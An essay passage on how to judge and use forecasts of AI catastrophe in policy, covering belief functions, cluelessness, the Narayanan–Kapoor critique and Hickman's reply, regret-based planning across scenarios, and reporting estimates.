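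The same probability can therefore come from very different evidence. In Lohn's system, an expert who gives catastrophe 25% might have strong evidence on both sides, or might have almost no evidence and consider catastrophe 99.7% plausible. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. These are good questions, but the calculations are sensitive to the analyst's choices. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, their combined Belief can be anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on what the analyst assumes about the rest of their opinions and how he or she handles conflict between them. A government also can't choose a policy from Belief and Plausibility alone.

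### Consequences that nobody can weigh

A person deciding what to do about AI also has to consider effects far beyond the event being forecast. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about such effects. Helping an elderly woman across a road slightly delays other people, which can change which children they conceive and everything those children later do. These effects could easily outweigh the help itself, but there is no more reason to expect them to be good than bad, so they don't change the expected value of helping. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

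*Complex* cluelessness is harder because there are specific reasons on both sides, so a forecaster can't assume they balance. For instance, alignment research might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also speed up AI development by making AI more useful to customers. The forecaster may have no principled way to weigh one effect against the other.

In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) adds that people can't conceive of many relevant futures. He argues that someone who cares equally about all consequences, however distant, therefore can't compare the overall value of different strategies. Not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad doesn't show that they balance exactly, which is a problem for the reply that they are as likely to be good as bad. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* accepts that the problem is serious but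 recommends starting from the reasons for and against a particular action instead of estimating its effect on total welfare.

These arguments cast more doubt on claims about which action is best than on forecasts. A forecaster can estimate when AI will automate programming without knowing whether this will be good for the universe. The problem does affect forecasts of how people will fare, because any list of outcomes needs an "anything else" category. A forecaster can give that category a 20% probability but can't say how good or bad it would be. This doesn't matter when comparing two policies if the category is equally likely, and equally good or bad, under both. If the choice of policy might change how likely or how good the category is, the comparison could reverse.

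### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a more practical objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they argue that governments have to justify burdensome restrictions to the people who bear them, and that nobody can justify any particular probability of extinction from AI. They consider three ways a forecaster might try to justify one.

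Insurers use reference classes, such as past accidents among similar drivers. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, makes a similar point about the deaths AI has caused so far. Extending that record would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current technology rather than the systems people worry about.

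Models can make up for missing precedents if the theory behind them is good. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen and how much damage they would do. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

The remaining basis for a number is judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and Narayanan and Kapoor found little in the written explanations beyond ordinary speculation. They also argue that a good track record can't show whose judgement to trust. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, reliably showing that the other forecaster is better would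 take about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and only slightly. Checking calibration directly would take far fewer forecasts. Among 200,000 forecasts, the cautious forecaster would give a probability of exactly 1% about 2,000 times, and about 10 of those events would happen instead of the expected 20. But nobody has thousands of resolved forecasts about anything like an AI catastrophe, so Narayanan and Kapoor's practical point still holds.

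Hickman (2024), who then worked at Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are still clearer than phrases such as "very unlikely", which people interpret very differently. She also cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, 13 days before it happened, while well-known outlets were still publishing articles that said Russia wouldn't invade. The example shows that a crowd can combine confusing evidence about an unusual event, but it only weakly supports forecasts of extinction, because countries have invaded their neighbours many times and the question resolved within weeks.

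Hickman's better argument is that critics also rely on estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible, but someone has to decide how wide the range is. Their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk is also a judgement about the same unprecedented event, and it needs as much justification as a forecaster's 5%. They reasonably put the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom, but allowing development to continue may also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it.

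How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. The tournament's medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If a measure would prevent extinction and costs a thousandth of the value that extinction would destroy, both figures justify it. If it costs a hundredth, only the experts' figure does. A government should therefore find the probability at which its choice would change before it worries about the exact estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor still see a use for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, which people can check, but they want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, which surveys that report only aggregate figures don't do.

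### Planning across scenarios

Planners speak of *deep uncertainty* when they don't know, or can't agree on, how likely the possible futures are. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision-making for these cases. Planners first list their goals and some candidate policies, then calculate how each policy would do under many combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which a promising policy fails, change the policy to cope with them, and test it again. They want a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

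One way to compare the policies is by *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy in the same future. The losses in this table are illustrative, with regrets in brackets.

| Policy | AI reaches a plateau | Steady progress | Fast takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 5 (1) | 60 (50) | 50 |
| Impose strict limits now | 12 (12) | 10 (6) | 10 (0) | 12 |
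| Prepare limits and impose them if warning signs appear | 2 (2) | 4 (0) | 18 (8) | 8 |

Preparing limits has the smallest maximum regret, so a planner can recommend it without estimating how likely a fast takeoff is. But the option with the lowest average loss depends on that probability. If the only possibilities are a plateau and a fast takeoff, preparing limits has the lowest average loss when the chance of a fast takeoff is between about 5% and 56%. Doing nothing is better below that range, and strict limits are better above it. A forecast of "somewhere between 10% and 50%" is therefore precise enough to settle this decision.

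In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe five AI scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built for policymakers. Each scenario has more than one ending.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| The Plateau | Larger models bring little improvement, and smaller, cheaper ones spread |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate increasingly useful AI agents |
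| Diplomacy | A major AI incident leads to a slowdown |
| Arms Race | The US and China back competing national efforts |
| Takeoff | AI that improves itself advances very rapidly |

The team chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI automates its own research and whether countries sign a binding safety agreement. The answers can combine in 512 ways. The team discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest, and revised the scenarios with help from 20 outside experts. It decided against giving each scenario a probability because it wanted policymakers to think about every possibility and the decisions that could lead to it.

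In one ending of the Plateau scenario, slower progress gives people time to adapt, and AI becomes an ordinary tool. In the other, a research group breaks the safeguards on a powerful model that anyone can download, and hackers use the unrestricted versions to launch a wave of cyberattacks. A policymaker who knew only that AI would plateau might wrongly assume there was little to prepare for.

Leaving out probabilities has drawbacks, however. Discarding implausible combinations is already a judgement about probability, but readers can't see how confident the team was. The team also left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, which it said were less relevant to policy but not unlikely. Anyone who treats the scenarios as a representative sample will therefore expect too much misuse.

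Unweighted scenarios also give readers no way to record what they have learned. In the Plateau scenario, progress has levelled off by late 2026, but that year AI solved famous mathematical problems and sped up research at Anthropic. The Plateau is now much less likely, yet it still has equal standing with the other four scenarios. The choice of scenarios can also decide which policy looks best. Anyone could make preparing limits look reckless by adding a scenario in which it starts a war, and the only good reason to leave that scenario out is that it is very improbable.

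### Planning for early and late arrival

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord uses probabilities but recommends planning for the whole distribution. He warns officials against choosing whichever credible date they prefer, and against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because by then it may be too late for anything but crude responses. Planning only for the most likely period would also be a mistake. Kokotajlo's earlier distribution gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 37% later, so a plan for the next term alone would probably be for the wrong period.

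Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. He thinks people who already work on AI risk may be giving it too much weight. Some valuable work, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book, takes five years or more to produce results. Plans for such work shouldn't depend heavily on today's leading companies or politicians, who may no longer matter by 2035.

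Ord considers a book that needs five years to have an effect. His distribution gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first. If the book would then be worthless, it keeps 80% of its expected value, so it is still the better choice if it would otherwise be worth more than 1.25 times as much as the best quick project (1 ÷ 0.8). Ord adds that work on AI risk may do more good now, while few people are doing it, which further favours quick projects.

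The advice still holds for earlier dates, but it supports less slow work. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows progress. If that milestone would make the book worthless, the book keeps at most 35–65% of its expected value. To match the quick project, it would have to be worth at least 1.5 to 2.9 times as much before that discount. Some slow projects could still be worth choosing, especially ones that produce something useful along the way.

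### What to report with an estimate

Readers can use a probability properly only if they know what it refers to and where it came from. The table shows how a forecaster might report the illustrative tree's result after combining it with a 70% chance of a takeoff by 2060.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | People permanently lose control of AI, whether or not they survive |
| Date | The takeoff that leads to this starts by 2060 |
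| Probability | 11% |
| Conditions | None; the figure allows for possible restraint. It would be 5% if restraint were certain and 14% if it were impossible |
| Interval | 6–22%, from halving and doubling the chance of catastrophe in every branch |
| Resilience | Another month of work would probably move the estimate by about three points |
| Guesses | The chances of restraint and catastrophe are judgements. The chance of a fast takeoff draws on two models, whose main inputs are also partly guesses |

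The 6–22% interval needs an explanation because it shows only how the result changes with some of the inputs, unlike an 80% interval for an arrival date. Lewis suggests comparing the estimate with what a better forecaster would say, for example "12%, but a group of superforecasters could plausibly say anything from 0% to 45%". Forecasters can also check their statements about an estimate's resilience by doing the extra work and seeing how far the estimate moves.
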